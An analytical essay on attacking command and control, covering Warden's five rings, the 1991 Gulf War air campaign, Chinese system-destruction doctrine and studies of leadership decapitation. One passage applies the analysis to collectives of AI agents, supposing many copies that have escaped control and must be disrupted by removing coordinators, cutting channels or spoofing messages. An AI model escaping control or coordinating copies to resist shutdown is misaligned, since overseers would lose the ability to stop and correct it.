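# Attacking command and control: paralysis, decapitation and jamming, against armies and against collectives of AI agents

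## What command and control is, and three ways to attack it

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and communications through which a force decides what to do and gets its parts to do it. In an army, this includes the commanders and their staffs, their headquarters, the radios and cables that connect them to the troops, and the routines that turn an order into movement. Some military doctrines aim for strategic paralysis, which means defeating an opponent by making it unable to direct or coordinate its forces, while leaving much of the fighting force intact. Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995) traces the idea back to the ancient Chinese writer Sun Tzu and, in its modern form, to J. F. C. Fuller, a British veteran of the First World War. Fuller compared an army to a body and held that paralysing its brain would stop it. Air forces took up the idea because aircraft could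 reach an enemy's command without first fighting through the troops in front of it. The best-known version is the theory of the American air planner John Warden.

*Mission Command* (2019), a U.S. Army doctrine manual, defines command and control more narrowly, as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over the forces under him. Command, in this usage, belongs to a person and never to a headquarters, and it includes both the right to decide and responsibility for the result. Control is the work of gathering information and passing it up and down the hierarchy and between neighbouring units, so that the commander knows the situation and the units know what to do. "Mission command" is the Army's name for one way of exercising C2, in which commanders state a purpose and leave the means to subordinates.

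According to Army doctrine, C2 by itself takes no ground and destroys no target, but without it the activities that do these things would have no common purpose. An attacker can therefore hope to make most of an army useless by destroying a small part of it.

### A brigade crossing a river

Suppose a brigade, several thousand soldiers with armoured vehicles, has to cross a river while an enemy holds the far bank. *FM 3-90.12*, a 2008 U.S. Army manual since replaced by newer doctrine, describes such a crossing as a race in which the attacker tries to build up strength on the far side faster than the defender can gather troops for a counterattack. Until the attacker has built up that strength, the river splits the brigade in two, and the defender can destroy the parts separately. By a rule of thumb from the military-history magazine *Armchair General*, about 200 vehicles an hour pass through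 one crossing site, and a mechanized brigade needs about four hours with two sites.

The brigade commander decides when the assault boats leave, when rafts start to carry tanks, and when the engineers join the rafts into a bridge. Under him, a crossing area commander controls every unit in a strip that normally reaches three to four kilometres back from each bank. A crossing site commander, usually a junior engineer officer, runs the rafts or the bridge at one site. Military police at traffic posts direct the convoys and relay messages between the crossing headquarters and moving units.

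These people can decide well only if others report. Fort Leonard Wood's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings*, by Major Bruce Leuthold, an engineer planner in the U.S. 1st Cavalry Division, describes how the division handled this in a water-crossing exercise in autumn 2023. A division contains several brigades, so the division commander made the decisions, and the commanders of the infantry and tank, artillery, engineer and aviation brigades told him whether the conditions for each step held. Before the boats could leave, the division had to hold the near bank, artillery had to be suppressing the defenders, and the smoke needed time to spread. Before the rafts could start, the assault troops had to silence enemy fire from the far bank. The commander could still go ahead with a condition missing if he judged that waiting was the greater risk.

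During the assault, the artillery, the smoke crews and the boats have to act at the same moment. If the smoke thins while the boats are in midstream, it does not help much that everyone else is doing their job perfectly. The brigade needs coherence, which is the degree to which the actions of a collective's members fit together without conflict, duplication or gaps. (A collective is any group of many actors, human or artificial, working toward shared ends.) It is a conflict if the artillery keeps shelling a bank where its own infantry has landed, a duplication if two battalions drive to the same raft, and a gap if every unit assumes that another is making the smoke.

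Coherence describes what the members do, and C2 is only one way to produce it. Rehearsal, a common plan and shared training also produce it, and their effects last for a while after the radios stop working. The coherence a force needs also depends on the task. Under U.S. Army doctrine, the landing phase of a helicopter assault requires precise synchronization, and the ground movement that follows requires less. A disruption that would ruin the brigade at the water's edge might therefore do it little harm an hour later, in open country on the other side.

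### Removing deciders, cutting connections, corrupting messages

An attacker can target the members of a command system, the connections between them, or the information those connections carry. Network researchers call the members nodes and the connections links, so a node attack removes members and a link attack cuts connections. A content attack leaves both in place and corrupts the information that passes through them. Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, compared attacking nodes to striking the enemy's head and attacking links to severing its neck.

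Suppose that shells hit the crossing headquarters and kill both the brigade commander and the crossing area commander. The rafts and radios still work and reports keep arriving, but the brigade can no longer make decisions. Nobody has the authority to launch the rafts while the smoke is still half-formed, or to move a battalion to a reserve site after shelling has closed its original one. The failure lasts until someone takes over, which may take minutes if the brigade has named a successor and much longer if several officers each believe that another is in charge. Libicki pointed out that a well-timed strike on a command centre can disrupt operations without hitting anyone of high rank, because the staff and equipment that assemble the picture of the battle are there too.

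Jamming leaves the headquarters intact but drowns out radio signals with interference. A river crossing relies heavily on a few channels. The U.S. Army's *River Crossing Command and Control* describes five bridge companies trying to report from five sites to one operations centre with meagre communications, and a battalion in Germany that cut its reports down to code letters to save time. When the channels are jammed, each site commander knows only his own stretch of bank, and the brigade commander has to rely on increasingly outdated information. They all still have the timetable, so they are likely to fall back on it. Leuthold warned that a crossing run by the clock can put rafts in the water before the smoke has taken effect. Officers keep making decisions that may be sensible locally but do not fit together.

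Theorists have long disagreed about which of these two targets matters more. The Prussian Carl von Clausewitz advised commanders to look for the enemy's centre of gravity, preferably a single one, on which the rest depends most. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, thought an enemy has many such hubs, which draw their strength mainly from their connections with one another. As Fadok explains, Boyd therefore wanted attackers to break the links between the hubs rather than attack the hubs themselves. Which target matters more depends partly on how the enemy has arranged its connections, and network theory describes this relationship mathematically.

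A content attack can mislead a force without destroying anything or cutting its communications. In the engineers' code letters, "Bravo" meant that the crossing equipment was on site and working. An enemy who could send a false "Bravo" under a site commander's name would draw a battalion to a bank with no rafts. Sending false messages that appear to come from a trusted source is called spoofing. The commander and units still act promptly, but the brigade does the wrong thing. It stays coherent at least until someone discovers the forgery. After that, the staff has to check genuine messages too, which takes time the brigade does not have in the race to the far bank.

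An attacker can also deceive an opponent through messages he overhears. In March 1945 the U.S. Ninth Army was preparing to cross the Rhine north of the Ruhr and wanted the Germans to expect the attack farther south, near Düsseldorf. According to the U.S. Army's crossing manual, it set up false radio nets whose traffic made two of the real assault divisions appear to be under the corps near Düsseldorf. It also built roads to false crossing sites, inflated dummy tanks and laid smoke along the river for eight days, until the defenders no longer took smoke as a sign of attack. The first of the two divisions crossed on 24 March against little opposition. German commanders were alive and in touch with their troops, but they misjudged the time, place and strength of the attack. The Army credits the deception with saving hundreds of lives, although with so many measures used at once, nobody can say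 how much the false radio traffic contributed.

Real campaigns mix the three kinds of attack. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a policy memorandum that Libicki quotes, set out to "deny information to, influence, degrade or destroy" an adversary's C2, which covers all three. Decapitation also falls into more than one category. It means killing, capturing or isolating an opponent's leaders to disable the organization, and an attacker can isolate a leader by cutting his links without physically harming him. One kind of attack can also set up another. An enemy who loses his secure channels may turn to open ones, where the attacker can listen. Libicki observed that the owner of a wrecked network looks for a replacement, while the owner of a slightly degraded one may not.

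### Four outcomes

Writers on these attacks often say that a force was "paralysed" or "defeated" without explaining what happened to it. These words can cover four different results.

| Outcome | What has happened | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The force does what it intended, but later | The boats leave an hour late and the crossing then goes to plan |
| Loss of coordination | Units keep acting, but their actions conflict, overlap or leave gaps | One battalion crosses without smoke while another waits for an order |
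| Collapse of resistance | Units stop fighting although nobody with authority has told them to | Crews abandon their vehicles on the bank or give themselves up in small groups |
| Surrender | Someone with authority over the force orders it to stop, and it obeys | The brigade commander capitulates and every battalion lays down its arms |

Even a delay can be decisive in a race. If 200 vehicles cross at each site every hour, an hour's delay leaves 200 fewer on the far bank at each site when the counterattack arrives. Libicki valued slowing an enemy's reactions at a chosen moment, such as the start of an attack, but cautioned that this is hard to do and harder to confirm.

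Whether a force collapses when it loses coordination depends on what its parts can do alone. Libicki contrasted Iraq's army in 1991, whose front-line troops showed little initiative once the links to their superiors had weakened, with the North Vietnamese, who also had a strict hierarchy but could operate for long periods out of touch with it. Against an enemy like the North Vietnamese, he thought, an attack on the centre might even free local commanders to fight better. But the Iraqi troops had also endured long deprivation and heavy bombing, either of which could have caused their inertia.

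Unlike the other outcomes, surrender requires a working command system. Someone must be able to give the order, the order must reach the troops, and they must accept it. Libicki's example was Bosnia, where the Bosnian Serbs fought on after the government in Belgrade agreed to peace terms in 1994. An attacker who destroys the enemy's C2 may therefore disrupt its coordination but prevent the surrender he wanted.

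Strategic paralysis, as defined above, is an extreme loss of coordination. Fadok's working definition also includes a prediction that disabling and disorienting an enemy will cause his will to collapse. That prediction needs its own evidence, and a count of destroyed headquarters does not provide it. The following sections judge each claim of success by which of the four outcomes the attack achieved.

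### Hubs, copies and coordinators

The damage from an attack on a node or link depends on how the force is organized. A centralized organization has one hub, a decentralized one has several, and a distributed one has none. The U.S. Army's river-crossing manual prescribes centralized control for a deliberate crossing, which is slow, heavily rehearsed and made against a strong defence. For a hasty crossing against weak resistance, it prescribes decentralized control, with units crossing at many places along a broad front. In a distributed crossing, every company would find its own ford and agree on timing with its neighbours.

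Centralizing command helps a force act coherently, but it also creates a hub worth attacking. Defense News reported in *Bridging the gap* (2023) that putting an engineer brigade under the 1st Cavalry Division's commander made it easier to coordinate a crossing by about 20,000 soldiers. Armies have tried to keep this coherence while reducing the vulnerability. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt imagined a force that leaves tactical initiative to its units while central commanders keep an overall view.

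A force can scatter its equipment and still depend on a hub. A headquarters spread over ten trucks is harder to hit, but the brigade may still be helpless without it. Libicki used the term physical decentralization for a force that spreads and duplicates its computers but still runs everything through one central design. He considered virtual decentralization the stronger form, in which subunits can operate on their own and use the centre only to improve their decisions.

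The same terms apply to groups of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. For example, it can run a program or search a set of files, then use the result to choose its next step. Copies are agents running on the same model weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. Copies begin with the same knowledge and habits, but one learns what another has found since starting work only through a channel such as a message or a shared file, so they depend on links much as soldiers do.

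A coordinator is an agent that assigns work to other agents. A collective is centralized if it has one coordinator and decentralized if it has several. Agents with no coordinator may take tasks from a shared list and settle conflicts among themselves, which makes their authority distributed. The list may still be a hub for their communications, because everything passes through it.

Many copies of an AI may be able to act as one. An opponent who faces thousands of agents, whether a rival state or people trying to stop agents that have escaped control, may be unable to find and shut down every one. The natural response is to attack what makes them act together, which could mean removing the coordinators, closing the channels or planting false messages. Fadok predicted a similar shift for human organizations in 1995. He expected networks of semi-autonomous agents to replace hierarchies, and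 attackers to turn from the vertical channels of command to the horizontal ones through which members cooperate. Copies differ from a brigade's officers in ways that could help either side. Any copy may be able to take over a lost coordinator's job, but a forged message that deceives one copy may well deceive the rest.

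## Warden's five rings and the theory of strategic paralysis

In May 1918 J. F. C. Fuller, a senior staff officer in the British Tank Corps, proposed to win the First World War by attacking German headquarters. That March a German offensive had driven back the British Fifth Army. Fuller concluded that the army gave way mainly because its headquarters lost touch with the troops and retreated, while many soldiers at the front were still willing to fight. His proposal, which historians call Plan 1919, depended on a fast new tank, the Medium D. Columns of these tanks, supported by aircraft, would drive through the German trenches and head for the divisional, corps and army headquarters behind them. Heavier tanks, infantry and artillery would attack the front once nobody was left to direct the German reserves.

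The war ended before anyone could try Fuller's plan. He wanted the attack on headquarters to disrupt the enemy's coordination so that the attack on the front could collapse its resistance. Many of the airmen who later pursued paralysis hoped to win without the attack on the front.

*Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) traces the idea through the American air service. William Mitchell, who commanded the air units of the U.S. First Army in 1918, wanted to strike an enemy's "great nerve centers" at the start of a war. His colleague Edgar Gorrell drew up a plan to bomb war industry and transport in four German regions, one after another. General Pershing, the American commander, never carried it out because he had too few bombers to both do this and support his troops. In the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School, where American airmen developed their doctrine, built on Gorrell's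 plan. Its teachers held that a modern economy is so interdependent that precise bombing of a few vital points would wreck both the war effort and the public's will to fight. According to Fadok, John Boyd and John Warden then shifted the target from the enemy's industry to his command.

### The five rings

Warden was an Air Force colonel who headed Checkmate, a planning staff in the Pentagon, when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In *The Enemy as a System* (1995) he applied his theory to any "strategic entity", by which he meant an organization that directs and sustains itself. A state, the Mafia and General Motors qualify, but an army does not, because others supply and direct it. Warden described every such entity as five concentric rings, from the most vital at the centre to the least vital at the edge.

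| Ring | In a state | In a drug cartel | Around a commander in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government, with its communications and security | Leader, with communications and security | The commander and his C2 system |
| Organic essentials | Energy, food and money | Coca and the means to process it | Ammunition, fuel and food |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields, factories | Roads, air routes, sea lanes | Roads, railways, pipelines, communication lines |
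| Population | The people | Growers, processors, distributors | Support personnel |
| Fighting forces | Military and police | Street soldiers | Aircraft, ships and troops |

The last column follows from Warden's claim that each part of a system is itself a system with the same five rings. He compares such a part to the human heart, which has its own control mechanism, energy supply, vessels, working cells and defences. A planner who cannot reach the enemy's capital, or whose government forbids attacking it, can repeat the analysis one level down, on the army in front of him.

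Warden put leadership at the centre because only leaders can decide to concede, and because nothing can replace the direction they give. He compared leadership to the brain, which no machine can take over from, although machines can stand in for a heart or a lung. The order of the rings also reflects how hard each is to attack. A state has one or two top leaders, a few dozen essential facilities, many roads and factories, and millions of people. Its armed forces are fewer than its people but are built to withstand attack. Warden called direct attacks on civilians morally reprehensible and thought a population's reaction too unpredictable to count on.

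Warden wrote that leaders had become harder to capture or kill in modern times but more dependent on communications, so an attacker might cut them off instead. Failing that, damage to the outer rings could persuade the leaders that resisting was not worth the damage. If they still refused to give in, the attacker could damage so much of the system that it became physically unable to resist, which is what Warden meant by strategic paralysis. Fadok contrasts this physical paralysis with the mental paralysis that Boyd sought by acting faster than an enemy could make sense of events.

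### Parallel attack and the formula for war

Warden wanted the attacker to hit the vital targets almost simultaneously, which he called parallel attack. In the older, serial method, an air force strikes one or two targets a day, which gives the enemy time to repair the damage, strengthen defences at the next likely target, disperse what he can and strike back. Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten points to aim at. If there are 300, an attacker hitting two a day needs five months to reach the last one, by which time repair crews may have the first one running again. If he hits most of them in the first few days, the repair crews have too many to handle and lack the power, transport and telephones to do the work.

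Parallel attack requires accuracy. Warden explained the disappointing results of bombing German industry in the Second World War by noting that more than half the bombs missed by well over a thousand yards. He wrote that most bombs aimed at Iraqi oil and electricity targets in 1991 fell within a few feet of them.

He summarized his view of war in a formula:

(Physical) × (Morale) = Outcome

"Physical" stands for the means of fighting and "morale" for the human side, including the will to go on. Because the two factors multiply, the outcome is close to zero if either one is, so the equation alone doesn't favor attacking equipment over morale. Warden favored attacking the physical side because he considered it perfectly knowable in theory, whereas nobody can predict how particular people will react.

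The argument holds only if bombing brings the physical factor close to zero. For example, if both factors are 1 before the war and bombing leaves a tenth of the enemy's means, the outcome is only 0.2 even when his morale doubles. If bombing leaves half and his morale rises by half, the outcome is 0.75, and he can probably fight on. In *Warden Vs Pape*, Bence (2000), a U.S. Air Force major, considers the assumption of near-total physical destruction the flaw in Warden's reasoning and cites North Vietnam, which kept fighting despite heavy physical damage.

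The formula also has no separate term for coordination. An army that lost its commander but kept all its tanks and its crews' determination would score as high as before, although according to the theory it would be useless. The formula matches the theory only if the command system counts as part of the physical factor and has enormous weight, so that losing a few telephone exchanges matters more than losing several hundred tanks. Whether that weight is justified depends on how the particular army works.

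### The argument step by step

Warden's case for attacking leadership rests on five claims:

1. An enemy is a system whose parts depend on one another.
2. The system has a directing centre.
3. An attacker can find that centre and hit it or cut it off.
4. Without the centre, the other parts cannot act effectively.
5. Leaders who see this happening, or see that it soon will, concede.

The parts of a state or an army clearly depend on one another, though it is harder to say how tightly, and how quickly the loss of one part affects the rest. Warden compared leadership to the sun, without which the planets would fly off into space. But a planet needs the sun's gravity at every moment, while training and a common plan can hold an army together for some time without its commander. Warden acknowledged that a strike on the centre always takes some time to affect the front. That delay may be long enough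 for the army to find another commander.

Warden treated the existence of a directing centre as true by definition, so no enemy could count as evidence against it. Bence objects that other parts of a system sometimes matter more than the centre. American forces have clear lines of succession and expect subordinates to act on the commander's intent without direct control. Bence argues that the decisive part of the American system in the Vietnam War was the public, which turned against the war whatever its leaders wanted.

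Warden allowed one exception. When a whole people rises up against an invader, each person fights as an individual and in effect becomes a strategic entity, which makes the rings less useful to a planner. He limited this exception to desperate defence and insisted that Maoist guerrillas, who have leaders and supplies, fit the model well. Yet the exception implies that attacking the centre achieves less as members become able to act without it. Many organizations fall somewhere between a centralized bureaucracy and a popular uprising, and Warden offered no way to tell in advance where a given enemy falls.

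### Iraq, 1991: the plan and the campaign

The 1991 Gulf War was the main test of Warden's claims about the effects of an attack. Within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, his staff drew up a plan called Instant Thunder, named in contrast to Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. It listed 84 targets, including government offices, communications, power stations, oil refineries and air defences, and allowed about a week to hit them. It largely ignored the Iraqi army in Kuwait, on the theory that the army would be helpless once the state behind it stopped working.

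Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the American air forces in the region, disliked that omission. Iraq had about 200,000 men in or near Kuwait, some of them on the Saudi border, and he had to be able to stop them if they advanced. He sent Warden back to Washington but kept several of his officers and much of his target list. According to Bence, the plan became the first of four phases. The second targeted the air defences over Kuwait, the third targeted the Iraqi troops there, and the fourth was air support for a ground offensive. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the overall commander, ran the first three phases together and gradually shifted the emphasis from Iraq's strategic targets to its army. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, describes a 43-day campaign, from 17 January to 28 February 1991, with the main ground offensive in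 the last 100 hours.

About 2 per cent of the coalition's air strikes went to leadership and communications targets. Most went to Iraqi ground forces and their supply lines. The low share proves little by itself, because one or two guided bombs were enough for a command bunker in Baghdad, while three B-52s might each drop 51 unguided bombs on a single brigade command post in Kuwait. The timing is better evidence of how closely the campaign followed Warden's idea. F-117 stealth bombers did most of the precision bombing in Baghdad. They dropped about 125 bombs on 15 leadership sites there during the war, with two bombs on the opening night and more than 20 on the last. Cruise missiles also hit the city, so this count is incomplete, but the strikes on the leadership were clearly not concentrated in the first hours. Bad weather slowed the whole campaign, and by the tenth day it had only reached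 the point planned for the fourth or fifth.

Accurate bombs made it easier to destroy a chosen building, but planners still struggled to find the leaders at the centre of Warden's rings and to know who was inside a target. Saddam Hussein survived unhurt. On 13 February two F-117s destroyed a Baghdad bunker that American intelligence had identified as a command post, killing hundreds of civilians who were sheltering inside. American commanders then sharply restricted strikes on the capital. After the war, United Nations inspectors found Iraqi nuclear sites that the coalition's planners had not known about, which counts against Warden's confidence that the physical side of an enemy is knowable.

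### What Iraqi commanders could still do

Iraq's air defences, a centralized network that linked radars, missile batteries and fighters through a small number of control centres, came closest to what Warden predicted. On the first night the coalition attacked the centres, the radars and the electricity supply together, and lost only one aircraft. Schwarzkopf declared air supremacy ten days later. The network had lost its coordination, but many batteries survived and kept firing, often without radar guidance. Even in this case, analysts could not work out how much the attacks on power and communications had contributed. Coalition aircraft also carried missiles that homed in on radar signals, and crews may have aimed poorly because they switched off their radars to stay alive, whether or not their command links were broken.

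The Iraqi air force continued to act after the coalition struck its command system. When coalition pilots began breaking open its hardened shelters in late January, Iraqi pilots flew more than 100 aircraft to Iran. Ground crews moved others into the open, changed their positions every day or so, and parked some beside mosques, which the coalition was reluctant to bomb. Iraq still had about 300 aircraft at the end of the war. Some of these moves may have been local initiative, but a mass flight to another country probably required orders from senior leaders.

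The army could still receive orders from Baghdad too. On 29 January, after twelve days of bombing, the Iraqi III Corps sent several columns across the Saudi border and occupied the town of Khafji for more than a day. The attack failed because coalition aircraft broke up the forces that tried to follow, but several units had carried out a planned operation together. Missile crews kept firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war. When the ground offensive began on 24 February, divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, turned to face the American armoured corps coming from the west. Baghdad ordered its troops out of Kuwait on the night of 25 February, and large columns were on the road within hours.

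The U.S. Air Force commissioned a large survey of the campaign after the war. The analysts had almost no access to Iraqi records or senior officials, which made the attacks on leadership and communications especially hard to judge. They concluded that these attacks had disrupted Iraqi command but had not brought down the regime or cut Baghdad off from its army, as some airmen had hoped. Warden wrote that the loss of communications made it very hard for Iraq's leaders to direct the war, which may well be true, and that such losses make it easier for dissidents to rebel. Iraqis did rebel in the south and the north in March 1991, but the government still commanded enough loyal troops to crush them.

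In terms of the four outcomes, the air defences lost coordination early, while the army in Kuwait suffered delay and some loss of coordination before many of its front-line units collapsed. Tens of thousands of soldiers surrendered, but bombing and deprivation may explain this just as well as cut communications do.

### Pape's criticism and Warden's reply

Warden and the political scientist Robert Pape had a long dispute over whether leaders concede when they see their system failing. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape distinguished three ways to coerce an enemy from the air. Punishment makes civilians suffer until they turn on their government, decapitation strikes leaders and their communications, and denial destroys the enemy's ability to take or hold the disputed territory. He argued that punishment and decapitation seldom work, and that denial sometimes does because leaders give up territory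 when they realize they will lose it anyway.

Pape identified three aims of decapitation in Iraq: killing Saddam Hussein, provoking a coup, and cutting the army off from its orders. None was achieved. He credited the bombing of the army instead, arguing that Iraq's leaders were ready to give up Kuwait because they saw their army being ground down. His evidence was that in the days before the ground offensive, Iraq agreed in talks through Moscow to leave, although not on the terms the United States demanded. But a conditional offer is weaker evidence than a withdrawal, and Bence points out that the Iraqi forces had shown no sign of retreating. The attacks on the army and the state also happened at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated by looking at the order of events.

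Warden replied in *Security Studies* in the winter of 1997–98. He rejected the comparison with earlier bombing campaigns, arguing that air forces had never before had the accuracy to strike a whole system in parallel. He also thought Pape had asked too narrow a question. *The Enemy as a System* already gives the reason: the United States wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, but it also wanted Iraq to be too weak to threaten its neighbours, and bombing only the troops in Kuwait would have left the factories and weapons programmes behind them untouched. This is a good argument for attacking a state's industry, but it gives less support to the claim that attacks on leaders paralyse armies. The undiscovered nuclear sites also show that Iraq's weapons programmes were not fully exposed to attack.

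In the same exchange, Pape held that precision had made air forces much better at destroying armies but had improved attacks on governments much less, since an attacker with accurate weapons still has to know which buildings a regime needs to survive. The strikes on Baghdad fit that view. Bence lists the limits of Pape's own theory. Denial can win concessions only over territory that the attacker can deny, the pressure has to continue until there is a settlement, and ground forces have to be ready to occupy the land. The theory also offers little guidance against an enemy without a large army.

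Warden's historical examples of leaders giving in are weaker than he suggested. He wrote that a few bombs around the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi in 1986 had driven him to make concessions, but two years later Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Warden also cited Nazi Germany, which fought on until Hitler died, to show that the leader matters most. The example supports that claim, but it also undermines the hope that leaders will yield when their system fails, because the Allies could by then reach every ring of the German state and Hitler had watched it fall apart without conceding.

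NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 looked like a better result. It began on 30 August, hit command sites, communication lines and weapon stores, and stopped two weeks later when the Serb leaders agreed to the United Nations' demands. Bence attributes the result to hitting leadership and forces together, and concludes that Warden's and Pape's theories work best in combination. But Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking territory from the Serbs during the same weeks, so Pape could count the case as evidence for denial.

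Despite these doubts, the theory shaped later campaigns. Davis, in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, found that Warden's emphasis on leadership targets strongly influenced American planning for the Balkans. Attackers tried versions of this approach against Iraq's leaders in 2003 and against Iran in 2025 and 2026. A critique in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that the five rings taught the Air Force to look for one decisive blow and neglect long campaigns against an enemy's supply lines, even though such campaigns have a better record.

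### System destruction warfare

Chinese military writers studied the American campaigns of the 1990s closely and developed a related doctrine. Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND, an American research institute, described it in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). The writers he examined see modern war as a contest between two "operational systems", each a temporary combination of command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. One side wins by making the other's system stop working as a whole, without having to destroy most of its forces.

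Engstrom found four kinds of target in this literature. An attacker can interrupt the flow of information, for instance by jamming data links. He can disable essential components, such as command posts and reconnaissance satellites. He can break up the system's structure by striking the nodes that join its parts. And he can disrupt its timing, so that detecting a target, hitting it and checking the result takes too long to be useful. The last resembles Boyd's interest in speed more than anything in Warden.

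Since 2022, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a newer concept called "multi-domain precision warfare". According to the reports, Chinese forces would use large data sets and AI to quickly find weak points in the American operational system, then strike them with joint forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

Like Warden, the Chinese writers hope to make most of an enemy's forces useless by destroying a few vital parts. But they concentrate on the enemy's military system rather than his whole state, and they attack the connections as much as the centre. Warden needed either a leader who would concede or an enemy state that could no longer resist at all. A Chinese commander could succeed just by keeping American ships, aircraft and satellites from working together for the weeks in which a campaign is decided. That claim is easier to defend than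 Warden's, but it has never faced a comparable test, because China has not fought a large war since 1979.

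## Killing or capturing leaders: what the record shows

The bombing of Baghdad in 1991 left Saddam Hussein unhurt, so it could not show how an organization behaves after losing its leader. But governments have killed or captured the heads of dozens of insurgent and terrorist groups, enough for researchers to compare the cases statistically. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether decapitation works.

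### The succession problem

To disable an organization by decapitation, an attacker has to find the leader, remove him, and exploit the confusion before a successor takes control.

Attackers fail at the first two steps more often than they succeed. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, counted 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgencies between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 per cent of cases and bombs in 29 per cent. Luck plays a large part. In 1916 American agents got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee, but he reportedly drank half the cup and became only slightly ill.

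The third step depends on whether the group can install a new leader before the attacker takes advantage of the gap. If a group needs ten days to do so and the attacker needs a month to overrun its bases, the group has almost three weeks to reorganize its defence. An army usually has little trouble replacing a leader in time because rank and named deputies settle who takes over. In other organizations, members may fight over the succession, or nobody may be able to do the old leader's job.

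Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, argues that terrorist groups find succession unusually hard because they are violent, secret, and held together by belief. A leader who asks people to risk their lives relies on personal charisma, which he cannot hand to a deputy. Secrecy discourages him from writing down how the group works, and he may fear his own subordinates as much as the police. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian group, had 170 of his followers murdered in one night because he suspected them of treachery. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Maoist Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence. Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but the money attracts a steady supply of new bosses. The cocaine trade continued after American and Colombian forces killed the trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993.

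### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing a group before and after a strike can overstate the strike's effect. A group that is already losing has more informers in its ranks and fewer places to hide, so its leader is easier to find, and it would probably have kept shrinking if he had lived.

Suppose there are 100 groups, half of them failing. A failing group has a 60 per cent chance of ending within the year and a healthy one has a 10 per cent chance, whether or not it loses its leader. The government catches the leaders of 40 failing groups and 10 healthy ones. Of the 50 groups that lost a leader, 25 end, compared with 10 of the 50 that did not. Decapitation appears to raise the chance of ending from 20 to 50 per cent, although it has no effect in this example.

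The opposite error is also possible. A government may hunt leaders hardest when a group is growing, and analysts may then blame a strike for a rise in attacks that began before it.

Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* deals with this problem by comparing assassinations that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. In one failed attempt, in November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded next to the platform where he had been speaking. Whether a leader dies in an attempt is largely a matter of chance, even though politics may determine when somebody tries to kill him. The countries whose leaders survived therefore show roughly what would have happened in the others if their leaders had lived.

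"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War", by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, about one in five of which succeeded. After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large wars. These results show that losing a leader can change what a state does, but not that it stops the state from acting.

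### Three studies of armed groups

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) reached the most pessimistic conclusion about killing or capturing leaders. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she examined 298 incidents since 1945 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist organizations. She counted an incident as a success if the organization became inactive within two years. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70 per cent of the organizations whose leaders were not attacked collapsed, and those whose leaders were attacked collapsed less often. Jordan suggested that losing a leader may invigorate a group and bring younger, more radical people to the top.

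Her comparison has a weakness that the example of the 100 groups leaves out. A group that falls apart in its first year has little time to lose its leader to a strike, so it usually ends up among the groups that never lost one and makes that category look fragile.

Price avoided this problem by following 207 groups year by year from 1970 to 2008. Each had made at least four attacks and killed at least one person, and he counted a group as finished once it had gone two years without an attack. He estimated that groups that had lost a leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end in a given year as groups that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. If a group had a 3 per cent chance of ending in a given year, a ratio of 4 would raise it to about 12 per cent, so the group would still probably survive the year.

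The effect shrank with the group's age. In Price's model, the ratio for a group aged *t* years is

ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073 *t*)

which gives about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2 after twenty. Price concluded that decapitation may have no effect by about the twentieth year, although the formula itself reaches 1, meaning no effect, only at about thirty. Few groups live that long, so the estimate for old groups is uncertain.

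Price also found that groups became more likely to end when a leader resigned or his own followers threw him out. The increases were smaller than after a death or arrest, but the difference was not statistically reliable. This fits the idea that succession itself weakens groups, although a failing group may also be more likely to throw out its leader. Weak groups might simply lose leaders more easily, so Price looked at leaders who died of illness or accident. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader in this way. This is evidence that losing a leader itself weakens a group, but there were only about a dozen such deaths.

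Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove leaders across 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. In years when the government removed the top leader, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when every attempt failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since an ordinary campaign in his data had about a 9 per cent chance of ending in any year. They are also imprecise, with a range of uncertainty on the first figure from about 12 to 43 points.

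Johnston checked whether successful and failed attempts had occurred in similar circumstances. Countries where attempts succeeded resembled those where they failed in wealth, type of government and military size, but had somewhat larger populations. Failed attempts did little measurable harm to the government's chances. His findings on violence are less secure, because the fall in killings and attacks became statistically clear only after he adjusted for region and type of attempt.

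### Why the studies disagree

Jordan (2012) reviewed the two newer studies in *Article Review 15*. She pointed out that Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, whereas most data on terrorism include only groups that do. Johnston also counted only top leaders, who may matter more than the deputies included in other data. His cases end in 2003, before the United States greatly expanded its drone strikes, and she noted that many later killings had not destroyed or substantially weakened the targeted group.

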